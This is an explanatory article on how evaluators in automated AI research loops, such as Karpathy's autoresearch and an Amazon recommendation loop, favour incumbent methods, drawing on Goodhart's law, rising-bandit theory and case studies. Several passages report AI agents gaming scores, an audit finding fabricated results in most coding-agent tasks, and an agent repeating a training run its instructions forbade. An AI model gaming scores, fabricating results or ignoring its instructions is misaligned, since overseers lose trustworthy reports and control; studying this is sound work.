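# Goodhart's law in automated research loops: how evaluators favour incumbent methods over better directions

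## Automated research loops, their evaluators and Goodhart's law

An automated research loop is a system in which AI agents repeatedly propose a change to some piece of work, run an experiment, score the result and decide what to keep. The evaluator is the part that turns a result into a score or verdict, and it may be a benchmark, a simulator, a language model or a person. The target is what the researchers really want. It usually takes too long or costs too much to measure in every trial, so the evaluator measures a proxy, which is a quicker or cheaper score that tends to go up when the target does. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that this kind of relationship tends to break down once people optimise for the proxy.

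The best-known result of Goodhart's law is a system that scores well but works badly. An evaluator can also give a poor score to an idea that would have won with more work, at larger scale or in a fairer comparison. A loop that discards such an idea keeps refining the method it already has.

### How a loop works

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a minimal example, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), in which an AI agent works overnight to improve a small language model on a single graphics processor. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and nobody changes it. The second is the training script, which contains the model's architecture, optimiser and training procedure, and is the only file the agent edits. The third contains instructions for the agent, which the user revises.

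An iteration starts with an idea, such as a higher learning rate. The agent edits the training script, saves the edit and runs the script, which trains a model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up. The evaluation code then computes one number, validation bits per byte, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Because the count is per byte and not per token (a chunk of text the model reads), results stay comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. If the number is lower than the best so far, the edit stays and the next idea builds on it. Otherwise, the agent undoes the edit. The agent applies this keep-or-revert rule about 12 times an hour, or about 100 times a night.

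Each edited script is a candidate. The candidate with the best score so far is the incumbent, and a new candidate that the agent compares with it is a challenger. A direction is a family of candidates built on the same idea, such as a different kind of attention layer. Unlike a single candidate, a direction can improve with more work.

Karpathy points out that the fixed five-minute training limit makes experiments comparable whatever the agent changes, and that the loop will find the best model for the user's machine within that limit. The score is nearly the same as the target for someone who wants a good model after five minutes of training, but it is a much looser proxy for someone who hopes to apply the discoveries to a model that trains for weeks.

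The same design works on larger problems. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran it for twelve weeks at Amazon on two systems that support book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments. On the more compute-intensive system, an iteration took 9 to 19 hours, and a challenger had to beat the best score by a set percentage. When the best score had barely moved over five iterations, a second AI model proposed a new strategy. The measure was how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. The loop reached 1.82 times the rate engineers had achieved in four weeks of manual work.

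It is hard to say how much research now runs in loops of exactly this kind, but AI systems do a good deal of the research at one leading developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August. The share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation, so the estimate is also subject to an evaluator's errors.

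### The score and the true quality

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, offers a notation for the difference between target and proxy. The letter *q* stands for the true quality of a piece of work, as an ideal evaluation would return it, and *e* for the evaluator that the system actually optimises. Either may give several numbers at once, for instance correctness, novelty and cost, in which case a rule *ω* combines them into one so that the loop can rank its results. For a run *τ* that starts from a task *x* and returns a solution *y(τ)*, the proxy-quality gap is

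Δ(τ) = | ω(e(τ)) − ω(q(x, y(τ))) |

When the score and the true quality *q* are both single numbers, the gap is the distance between them. In general nobody can compute *q*, so designers try to narrow the gap without being able to measure it.

Akhbari applies the notation to ten published systems. Some evolve algorithms, some write scheduling policies for computing clusters, and one set of automated alignment researchers looks for better ways to supervise AI models. In Akhbari's reading, none of the ten papers made the evaluator a central part of its contribution. Most used a metric that came with the task and focused their new ideas on the search.

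That division of labour is risky because the search selects for the evaluator's mistakes. A loop returns the run with the highest *e* and never observes *q*. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus some error. A candidate can then rank first because it is good, because it has a large positive error, or through some of both. The longer the list, the more likely it is that some candidates have very large positive errors, and those candidates tend to rank near the top.

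As an invented example, suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 10 candidates then has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true quality of about 1.1. With 100 candidates, the number Karpathy's loop tests in a night, these rise to 3.5 and 1.8, and with 1,000 they reach 4.6 and 2.3. More search still finds better work, but the overstatement grows at the same rate. Real candidates build on one another, so the figures are only an illustration. In a real loop, averaging repeated runs also reduces the part of the error that comes from random variation, but not the part that comes from measuring the wrong thing.

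Akhbari calls this loss from selecting on a faulty score the overfitting tax, by analogy with a model that does well on its training data and worse on a test set. In a loop that generates new candidates from old ones, the tax depends on the total number of runs scored, so spreading the same budget over more generations does not necessarily help.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Goodhart was writing in 1975 about British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original statement, which is about any observed statistical regularity: it "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The catchier version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits it to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn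 Strathern a year later. (In that version "target" means the score that people chase. In the vocabulary of research loops used above, the target is the quality behind the score.)

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect described in the previous section. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If a training change ranks first out of a hundred, some of its lead probably comes from quirks of the validation text. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of Goodhart effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

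*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extreme values that optimisation reaches. Chandran and colleagues seem to have encountered it in their cheaper system, which sorts books into nested clusters and scores how similar the books in each cluster are. The agent found that it could always raise the score by making finer clusters, and the deeper levels ended up as clusters of one book each, which were useless for browsing. The team added a constraint and a measure of usability, but none of the system's 15 runs met all three of the team's criteria, and the team concluded that the conflict between the criteria was structural.

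*Causal* Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be longer, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more strictly, for cases where somebody acts on the measure or its causes. They would count choosing among existing answers by length as one of the first two kinds.

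In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the failure. For example, an AI agent rewarded by score may find a way to raise the score without improving the method. Gaming of this general kind is common enough to matter. Akhbari cites an audit that found fabricated or invalid experimental results in 8 of 10 coding-agent tasks.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur. It calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. The normal distribution in the example above has thin tails, which is why true quality kept rising. With long-tailed errors, a few candidates with enormous errors can fill the top of the ranking, so an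 evaluator that is accurate on average may still be a bad one to use for an overnight search.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning allows one to discount a high score in advance. In the example with equal spreads of quality and error, the right discount is one half. Halving every score corrects what the researchers believe about the winner, but it leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins. Discounting can change the winner only if some candidates need a different discount from others, perhaps because the evaluator measures them less reliably or because the loop has put less work into them.

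### False acceptance and false rejection

Most writing on Goodhart's law starts from the candidates that are accepted. In their basic model, Manheim and Garrabrant have a regulator accept every state whose score reaches some threshold, then analyze how good the accepted states are. Their analysis leaves out the rejected states, including any that were excellent.

A loop can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance, it keeps a candidate that scores well on the proxy *e* but is no better than the incumbent on the target *q*. In a false rejection, it discards a candidate or direction that would have done better on the target. For a challenger *c* and an incumbent *b*, where higher scores are better, a false acceptance means that *e(c)* > *e(b)* although *q(c)* ≤ *q(b)*. A false rejection, in its simplest form, means that *e(c)* ≤ *e(b)* although *q(c)* > *q(b)*.

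One mistake can lead to the other. In the numerical example, the best of 100 candidates has a score of about 3.5 but a true quality of about 1.8. A challenger with a true quality of 2.5 is clearly better, but to beat the incumbent's inflated score it needs an error of about 1 or more in its favour. This happens roughly 15% of the time. Otherwise, the loop reverts to the worse method.

A loop can wrongly reject a direction even if *e* equals *q* exactly, because an accurate score for a rough first version may still be a poor predictor of how good the tenth version would be. Akhbari's gap can be zero in such a case, since it compares a score with the quality of the work that a run returned.

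False acceptances are also more likely to be discovered. The loop builds on the accepted work, people try to use it, and someone notices a flaw, such as clusters that contain one book each. A false rejection is logged with a poor score, just as a correct rejection is. Only further work on the idea would show that the rejection was wrong, and nobody does that work once the idea has been rejected. Meanwhile the loop looks busy. One run at Amazon spent five consecutive iterations trying to improve an earlier architecture, and all the results stayed within ±0.008 on the cluster-similarity score, on which the hand-tuned baseline had reached 0.348.

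Loops should not give every failed idea another chance. Chandran and colleagues' agent often retried failed ideas. It trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times across several runs, although its instructions said not to try this again, and the model overfitted each time. The agent justified the repeats by saying that the context was different this time. To prevent this, the team kept a lasting record of findings, including failures, that later runs could read. Such a record saves computing time when an idea was rightly rejected, as training for 100 epochs seems to have been, but it also discourages every later agent from retrying a better idea that was wrongly rejected.

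## Why a better direction can score worse at first

A direction can score below the incumbent at first and above it later because it improves more slowly but for longer. An invented example shows how a loop can reject such a direction even when its evaluator is accurate, and what avoiding this would require.

### Two directions

Suppose that direction A is a familiar method with little room for improvement, and direction B is a new one with a lot. After *n* trials of work on a direction, its best candidate scores

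A(*n*) = 85 − 5(0.8^*n*)

B(*n*) = 95 − 25(0.9^*n*)

A can approach a score of 85 but never pass it, and each trial closes a fifth of the remaining distance. B can approach 95, and each trial closes a tenth of its remaining distance. The scores contain no noise and equal the true quality.

| Trials | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.00 | 72.50 |
| 2 | 81.80 | 74.75 |
| 5 | 83.36 | 80.24 |
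| 7 | 83.95 | 83.04 |
| 8 | 84.16 | 84.24 |
| 9 | 84.33 | 85.31 |
| 15 | 84.82 | 89.85 |
| 20 | 84.94 | 91.96 |
| 30 | 84.99 | 93.94 |

With equal work, B takes the lead at the eighth trial. A challenger rarely gets equal work, though, because the loop has usually been refining the incumbent for some time. Against an A that is already close to 85, B needs nine trials to take the lead. A keep-or-revert rule compares B's first candidate, which scores 72.5, with the incumbent and reverts it. If an agent proposes B again a week later, B starts from 72.5 and the rule reverts it again. An evaluator that allows five trials also rejects B.

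B's second trial adds 2.25 points and A's adds only 0.8. Keep-or-revert doesn't take this rate of improvement into account, but an evaluator that measured it as well as the level would give a reason to continue with B.

### What patience costs

Most new directions are not like B. Suppose one in 20 is, and the other 19 never pass 85. A loop that gives each new direction nine trials needs about 180 trials, on average, to find one like B. The gain is at most 10 points, and most of it comes later, because B has only just passed 85 after nine trials. B takes 16 trials to reach 90 and 31 to reach 94.

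The table below gives the expected gain for a loop that has already refined A to about 85 and keeps it as a fallback. The loop tests new directions one at a time, for nine trials each. When one passes 85, the loop spends all its remaining trials on it.

| Trials available | Chance of finding a direction like B | Expected gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 18 | 10% | 0.3 |
| 45 | 23% | 1.6 |
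| 99 | 43% | 3.8 |
| 180 | 64% | 6.1 |
| 360 | 87% | 8.6 |

A loop with a small budget should favour the incumbent. If it has only seven trials in total, A is the better direction even for someone who knows both curves in advance. With 18 spare trials, the expected gain is a third of a point, which may not justify the computing bill. With a night of about 100 trials, the loop is more likely than not to find nothing, but the expected gain is nearly four points.

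It also makes sense to stay with an incumbent that is still improving quickly. In a long run, a nine-trial test of another direction has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to about 10 points, an expected gain of roughly 0.056 points per trial. A's early trials add much more than that, but its fourteenth adds 0.055, so from about that point on, it is better to test other directions.

The case for the incumbent is much stronger if every trial's score matters and not just the final one, perhaps because customers use whichever version the loop is trying. B averages about 80 over its first nine trials, so testing it costs 48 points in total compared with staying at 85. Suppose that testing a poor direction costs the same. If *N* trials remain and the direction turns out to be like B, the loop gains about 10*N* − 225 points overall, where the 225 is the cost of the slow start. A test is worthwhile on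 average if

(10*N* − 225) / 20 > 48 × 19/20

which means that at least 114 trials must remain. With fewer, the loop should stay with A, although it will sometimes miss a better direction by doing so.

### Rising bandits

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm's average reward is fixed. In a rising or improving bandit, an arm's reward grows each time the player chooses it and otherwise stays the same. An arm corresponds to a research direction, and choosing it corresponds to running a trial.

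*Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (Heidari, Kearns and Roth, 2016) begins with an example that resembles keep-or-revert. In each of *T* rounds, a player chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of *i*/*T* on its *i*-th pull, and the other always gives 0.1. Always choosing the steady arm never looks wrong at the time, because the rising arm would give only 1/*T* on the next pull. But over 100 rounds the steady arm gives a total of 10, while the rising arm would have given 50.5. Policy regret is the difference between the player's total reward and the total from the best possible plan.

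Heidari and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that an arm's reward never falls as it gets more pulls, and that each pull raises the reward by no more than the one before (a concave curve). They show that the best plan is then to pull a single arm throughout, but the player has to find out which one. Their method pulls every remaining arm once per round and keeps two estimates of each arm's total reward: a pessimistic one, which assumes that the arm will never improve again, and an optimistic one, which assumes that it will keep improving at its latest rate until it reaches the maximum. Once an arm's optimistic estimate falls below another arm's pessimistic one, the player can safely drop the first arm.

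Directions A and B satisfy these assumptions if their scores are divided by 100. With a horizon of 100 trials, the method never drops B, because B's early rate of improvement keeps its optimistic estimate high. The method can drop A after trying each direction 13 times.

For *n* arms, the regret is at most *n* times τ, the number of pulls per arm needed to tell the best arm from the others. Heidari and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. In their worst case, all arms rise identically to 0.5, after which one continues to 1 and the rest stay flat. The player has to take arms to 0.5 one by one, and on average tries about half before finding the good one.

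These results require diminishing returns. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) proves that without this assumption, there is a problem with two arms and no noise in which every method loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Two directions may produce the same scores for 50 trials, after which one stays flat and the other improves sharply. A rule based only on scores has to treat them alike, so it either stops at trial 50 and misses the improvement or continues and wastes trials on the flat one. No evaluator can avoid this without other information about the directions. I expect real research to break the assumption of diminishing returns fairly often, for instance when a method does nothing useful until its last component works.

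When returns diminish, methods that project each arm's recent improvement forward can also work when scores are noisy. Metelli and colleagues give one such method. If the curves level off quickly enough, its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In a test with two arms, where the better one overtakes the other only after many pulls, the method did no better than existing methods for changing rewards for about 20,000 rounds, then beat them all. But in a test with a more varied set of 15 arms, it came second to an existing method that had no guarantee for this kind of problem.

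A research loop usually cares about the final result more than about the rewards along the way. Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023), in *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, study that version, in which the player has a fixed budget and must name the arm that would be best at the end of it. They prove that below a minimum budget, no method can guarantee to do better than a random guess, even with noiseless scores and diminishing returns. The minimum is

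*T* ≥ Σ (1 / (8Δᵢ))^(1/(β−1))

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, Δᵢ is the final gap between arm *i* and the best arm, and β describes how quickly improvements die away (the *n*-th improvement is at most proportional to *n*^(−β)). For a gap of 0.01, each inferior arm adds 12.5 pulls to the minimum if β is 2, but about 156 if β is 1.5. Slow improvement therefore makes patience far more expensive.

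Mussi and colleagues also ran a simulation with five arms, in which the best arm changes at a budget of 185 pulls. Below that budget, every method they tried chose wrongly more than 20% of the time. Shortly above it, a method that used optimistic projections consistently chose correctly. Another method, which worked in phases and dropped the arm with the lowest recent average after each one, needed a budget of more than 1,000 pulls to get its error rate below 5%. Stopping weak-looking trials early carries a similar risk.

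The worst-case guarantees are weak when there are many directions. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum and Ravichandran) shows that with *k* arms, where each arm is a direction, any method, even one that makes random choices, can earn a total reward smaller than the best arm's by a factor of order √*k*. For methods that make no random choices, the factor is of order *k*. With 20 directions, these factors are about 4.5 and 20, ignoring constants.

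*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) improves on this for curves that rise early. Its rule takes the arms in random order and stays with one as long as its reward after *t* pulls is at least *m*(*t*/τ)^α, where *m* is an estimate of the best final reward and τ is now the length of the run. After τ/4 pulls, an arm must have reached a quarter of *m* if α is 1, or half of *m* if α is 0.5. The smaller α wastes less time on poor arms, but it can drop the best arm if that arm rises too slowly. If all the curves rise early enough for α = 0.5 to be safe, the factor for 20 arms falls to about 2.7, again ignoring constants. Blum and colleagues suggest choosing α from complete learning curves on similar past problems. To do that, a research loop would need a record of how the directions it did not abandon turned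 out.

### Vision transformers

Image recognition offers a well-known case of a real crossing. For years, the leading systems were convolutional networks, which have two assumptions built into their design: that nearby pixels are related, and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. The transformer, an architecture already standard for text, has few such assumptions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut images into small square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were words.

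The team at Google pre-trained their vision transformers on three datasets: ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) and Google's own JFT-300M (303 million). They then fine-tuned every model on ImageNet and measured how often its top answer was correct.

| Pre-training data | Base transformer | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k (14 million) | 83.97% | 85.15% |
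| JFT-300M (303 million) | 84.15% | 87.12% |

With ImageNet alone, convolutional networks did better than the transformers, even though the team had tuned three settings that limit overfitting on small datasets. With the larger datasets, the transformers overtook them. After further refinements, a large transformer reached 87.76% accuracy, compared with 87.54% for the best comparable convolutional network. Pre-training the transformer took 680 core-days on Google's chips, compared with 9,900 for the convolutional network.

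To check that the amount of data was responsible, Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M with the same settings. When trained on 9 million images, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but it did better when trained on 90 million or more. A larger pair of models showed the same reversal.

An automated loop that scored candidates on ImageNet alone would probably have rejected the vision transformer. It would also have wrongly concluded that larger models were worse, since the Large model scored below the Base model on ImageNet but well above it on JFT-300M. More trials might not have helped, because the rankings changed as the training data grew, not as researchers made more attempts. An evaluator that allows many trials can still reject a better direction if it runs them all at a scale where that direction loses.

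Tuning a candidate also mattered, on a smaller scale. A simpler way of reading out the transformer's answer performed very poorly at first. The team traced the whole difference to the learning rate, and with a suitable one, the simpler version worked about as well as the original.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods have overtaken systems built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem throughout the history of AI. In Sutton's account, building in that knowledge "always helps in the short term", but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a method that makes better use of growing computing power through search or learning. The examples include chess and Go, where large-scale search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems that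 used knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

In the two-direction model, with computing power in place of trials, methods with built-in knowledge follow a curve like A's and general methods follow one like B's. Sutton thinks researchers choose built-in knowledge because they act as if the available computing power were constant. An evaluator with a fixed training budget, such as the five minutes in Karpathy's loop, makes that assumption explicit.

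The bitter lesson is hard to apply because the winners are much easier to identify afterwards. lydianottingham writes in *the bitter lesson six years on* that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight". A history of breakthroughs includes the general methods that started behind and won, but leaves out those that never caught up. It is good evidence that a low-scoring direction can win later, but it gives little idea of how many of today's low-scoring directions will.

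Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert outsider, objects that when Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective, he could mean in five years or in a hundred. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it also judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses that the approach of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, an evaluator would have been right to reject that approach in 1997 for any project due to finish within a few years.

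Nielsen also questions the choice of examples. Nobody builds operating systems with deep learning, and in factoring large integers, better algorithms have contributed far more than faster computers. Such problems drop out of the comparison if "AI" means only the problems that resist hand-designed solutions. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* argues that even language models work because of the scale of human data and not just computation. The vision transformer also needed far more labelled images, so its success can't be credited to computing power alone.

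Someone designing an evaluator still needs to know what share of directions that start out weak eventually win. The calculation above assumed one in 20. If the share is one in 100, finding a direction like B takes about 900 trials on average. When every trial's score counts, a test is then worthwhile only if almost 500 trials remain.

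## Choosing what the score measures

The choice of score can determine whether a loop makes any progress. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) tested this in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* by running the same search system under several scores and comparing how much progress each run made.

### One search under several scores

The system looked for programs that solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A 3-SAT problem has *N* variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". A solution makes every clause true. Each problem used in the search had 4.3 clauses per variable and a hidden solution built in, so it was solvable.

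The starting solver simulates a physical system that comes to rest when it finds a solution, and its speed is measured by the number of simulation steps it needs. AI agents edited the system's equations. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with more than 1,000. But tests on large problems take a lot of computation, so the loop has to score most solvers largely on their results on small ones.

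Zhang and colleagues compared the runs by their reach, which is the largest problem size at which a solver solves more than half of 100 test problems within a set number of steps. Each size is about 1.4 times the one before: 453, 640, 905, 1,280, 1,810 and 2,560. Reach doesn't rely on predictions about untested sizes. It is coarse, though, since two solvers with the same reach can differ greatly in speed, and it cannot exceed 2,560, the largest size tested. Every run started from the same solver, which had a reach of 453.

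| Score that guided the search | New solvers | Reach after 56 new solvers | Final reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of evolving objectives | 166 | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the supervising agent | 166 | 905 | 905 |
| Fixed expert objective, run 1 | 166 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Fixed expert objective, run 2 | 166 | 640 | 640 |
| Fixed solve rate at 320 variables | 62 | 453 | 453 |
| Fixed objective written by a language model | 62 | 905 | 905 |
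| Fixed average-log objective, run 1 | 62 | 453 | 453 |
| Fixed average-log objective, run 2 | 57 | 453 | 453 |

Scoring solvers by their solve rate at 320 variables never led to any progress. The starting solver could already handle most problems with 453 variables, so even a much better solver would have scored about the same at 320.

The table has only one or two runs per setting, so it is weak evidence about whether the consensus is better than the expert objective. The two expert runs had identical settings but finished four rungs apart, with the consensus run in between. An earlier consensus search reached 1,810, but it combined work from several separate searches. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), a study of similar searches, shows that single runs can mislead. On one task, the search strategy that came last with one run came first with forty.

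The poor results of the solve-rate and average-log objectives are also not representative of fixed scores, because Zhang and colleagues picked the simple fixed objectives after searching earlier results for scores that stopped rewarding progress or ranked solvers badly. The runs show that a badly chosen score can stall a search, but not how often this happens. The runs also used different amounts of computing, because a solver's score determined whether it went on to the more compute-intensive tests.

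On newly generated problems, the fastest solver came from the first expert run. On problems with 1,810 variables, it needed a median of 68,000 steps, compared with 113,000 and 125,000 for the two leading solvers from the original consensus search. A tuned version of the starting solver needed about 3.1 million.

The choice of test problems also matters. The stated goal was to solve hard, large 3-SAT problems in general. The search found a better method for the problems in its tests, which had built-in solutions, but the advantage did not carry over to problems without them. On hard problems of that kind with 640 variables, the leading consensus solver needed about 124,000 steps, while the tuned starting solver needed 71,000.

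### A prediction from small problems

The expert objective estimates how many steps a solver would need on a problem with 2,000 variables. It fits a power law and an exponential to the solver's results on smaller problems, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to the curve that fits better.

Tests on small problems may not show which growth curve is right. Suppose the compute a solver needs rises by a factor of 2.83 between 160 and 320 variables. A power law through these two points predicts a further 16-fold rise by 2,000 variables, while an exponential predicts a rise of about 55,000-fold.

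The results of one solver, design 247, fitted a power law almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.9985), so the exponential prediction had almost no influence. The expert objective ranked the solver second of the 414 in the archive, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. Design 340, which had a reach of 1,810, came sixth. The consensus ranked design 247 only 172nd, because many of the objectives in the consensus reward results on large problems.

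Zhang and colleagues present this as a weakness of the expert objective that the consensus corrects. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.96, so two scores can correlate strongly overall and still disagree about the top few candidates, which are the ones a loop builds on.

However, design 247 ranks low because it hasn't been tested on large problems, not because it failed on them. A score that rewards only demonstrated results protects the loop from false acceptances, but it puts every new solver at a disadvantage until it has been tested on larger problems. When two scores differ this much for a candidate, running it on a larger problem is more informative than choosing between the scores.

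### How consensus scoring works

In the consensus runs, a language model wrote new scoring functions, called objectives, during the search. By the end of the original search there were 42, including the expert's. A fixed procedure combined them into one ranking. The example below applies this procedure to four invented solvers and three objectives.

The first step is to score every solver with every objective and convert the scores into ranks, where 0 is best. Ranks make it possible to combine objectives with different units. A missing or failed result counts as the worst possible score.

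| Solver | Objective 1: predicted cost at 2,000 variables | Objective 2: steps on small problems | Objective 3: largest problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The second step measures how similar the rankings are, using Kendall's τ. For two objectives, τ is the number of solver pairs in the same order under both, minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Four solvers make six pairs. Only W and X are in opposite orders under objectives 1 and 2, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It is 0 for objectives 1 and 3, and −0.33 for objectives 2 and 3.

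The third step gives each objective *i* a weight proportional to

max(*m*ᵢ, 0) × 0.9^(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

where *m*ᵢ is the median of its τ values with all the other objectives, *t*ᵢ is the round in which the language model wrote it, and *t* is the latest such round. The first factor favours objectives that agree with the rest, and any objective whose median is zero or negative gets no weight. The second factor favours recent objectives.

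Suppose the three objectives date from rounds 1, 2 and 3 and have medians of 0.33, 0.17 and −0.17. Before scaling, their weights are 0.33 × 0.81 = 0.27, 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.15, and 0. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.

The last step is a weighted Borda count, a voting method. Each solver's consensus score is the weighted average of its ranks, divided by the worst possible rank (here 3), so 0 is best and 1 is worst. W scores 0.12, X 0.21, Y 0.67 and Z 1.

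Z therefore comes last, although it solved the largest problem. With equal weights it would have come third. Objectives 1 and 2 agree because both rely on results from small problems, and the procedure treats their agreement as a sign of quality.

### Agreement and the lone objective

Zhang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. If most of the objectives share a flaw, agreement among them increases their weights, and the procedure cannot distinguish an informative majority from an "echo chamber of redundant proxies".

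Duplicates alone can reverse a result. Suppose the language model in the example writes two more objectives that rank the solvers exactly as objective 3 does. The median for objective 3 and its copies rises to 0.5, while the medians for objectives 1 and 2 fall to 0 or below. Z moves from last place to first without any new experiment.

Agreement is good evidence when the objectives make different mistakes. If each objective's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of *k* objectives has an error variance of

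σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

Averaging 23 objectives reduces the error variance by a factor of 23 if their errors are independent, but by a factor of only about 1.4 if the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

In the 3-SAT study, a group of 23 objectives linked by rank correlations of at least 0.7 held 74% of the total weight. Rankings can be similar because they are all roughly right, so these correlations do not prove that the objectives shared errors. But the same language model wrote nearly all the objectives, which makes shared errors more likely.

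To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues used a supervising agent that compared the objectives with the research goal and scaled their weights up or down. The agent shifted influence towards results on large problems, but the share held by the group of 23 rose to 90%. The final reach was 1,280 with the agent and 905 without it, but again each figure comes from a single run.

Agreement weighting can also give zero weight to a lone objective that is right, as the example shows. A bonus for recent objectives doesn't help, because it multiplies that zero. The supervising agent's adjustment can't restore the weight either, although it can reduce a popular objective's weight to zero. The lone objective can regain weight only if the language model writes more objectives like it, or if the older ones change the balance in some other way.

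Two of the 42 objectives show why it matters how a loop decides to give an objective no weight. Objective 17 required solvers to solve a larger share of the problems than the study's majority rule did, which could favour solvers that did well on many small sizes over those that reached large ones. The supervising agent gave it no weight, for a reason that a person can check. Objective 32 estimated how far a solver would exceed its step limit at the next problem size. It received no weight only because its ranking disagreed with most of the others, and it is unknown whether its ranking was right.

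The expert objective had a similar fate. The supervising agent's final list of multipliers set it to zero, although a separate run guided by that objective alone had produced the fastest solver in the study. (The agent made this list after the last solver, so it did not affect the search.)

An evaluator could reduce the risk by giving each objective a small minimum weight, or by occasionally running a full test on the candidate that scores highest on an objective with no weight. If that candidate does well, the objective deserves more weight, because its record of picking good candidates is better evidence of its value than its popularity.

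### What a single number can hide

A single score can omit something important or hide it in an average. Amazon's book-clustering system, which Chandran and colleagues call System B, had the first problem.

System B gives each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to the same broad cluster, those with the same first two codes belong to a narrower one, and so on. The main score was

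0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

where L1, L2 and L3 measure how similar the books within a cluster are at the first three levels. The weights reflect how often customers encounter each level. Assigning books at random gives a score of about 0.26, the hand-tuned system scored 0.348, and the agent raised this to 0.691 in the first phase of the project.

The agent also raised the score by enlarging the codebook, the set of available codes, until the clusters were too small for browsing. This is the earlier example of extremal Goodhart. Different weights would probably not have solved the problem, since splitting clusters tends to raise all three of the formula's terms, and none of them measured whether a cluster was big enough to be useful.

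The team limited the number of levels and added measures of genre purity and cluster size. It later also switched to descriptions based only on the books' content, and the best score fell from 0.692 to 0.633. Chandran and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the limits of those descriptions and partly to the purity constraint, which stopped the agent from making up the loss with a larger codebook. So a lower score can be a sign that the evaluator has become harder to exploit. Descriptions that combined content with customer behaviour then raised the best score to 0.735.

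In more than 150 iterations, the agent never met the team's requirements for similarity, purity and cluster size at the same time, so the team designed a separate processing step outside the model. That was sensible, but every run used the same general kind of clustering model, so the runs don't show whether a different kind could meet all three requirements. The team also hadn't yet checked the scores against what customers do.

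In an example of the second problem, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an AI agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns around the world. The agent had to find one formula for all regions, based on inputs such as dryness, rainfall and temperature. The original model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering the predictions would reduce this error but can make them less accurate in places that do burn, such as boreal forests.

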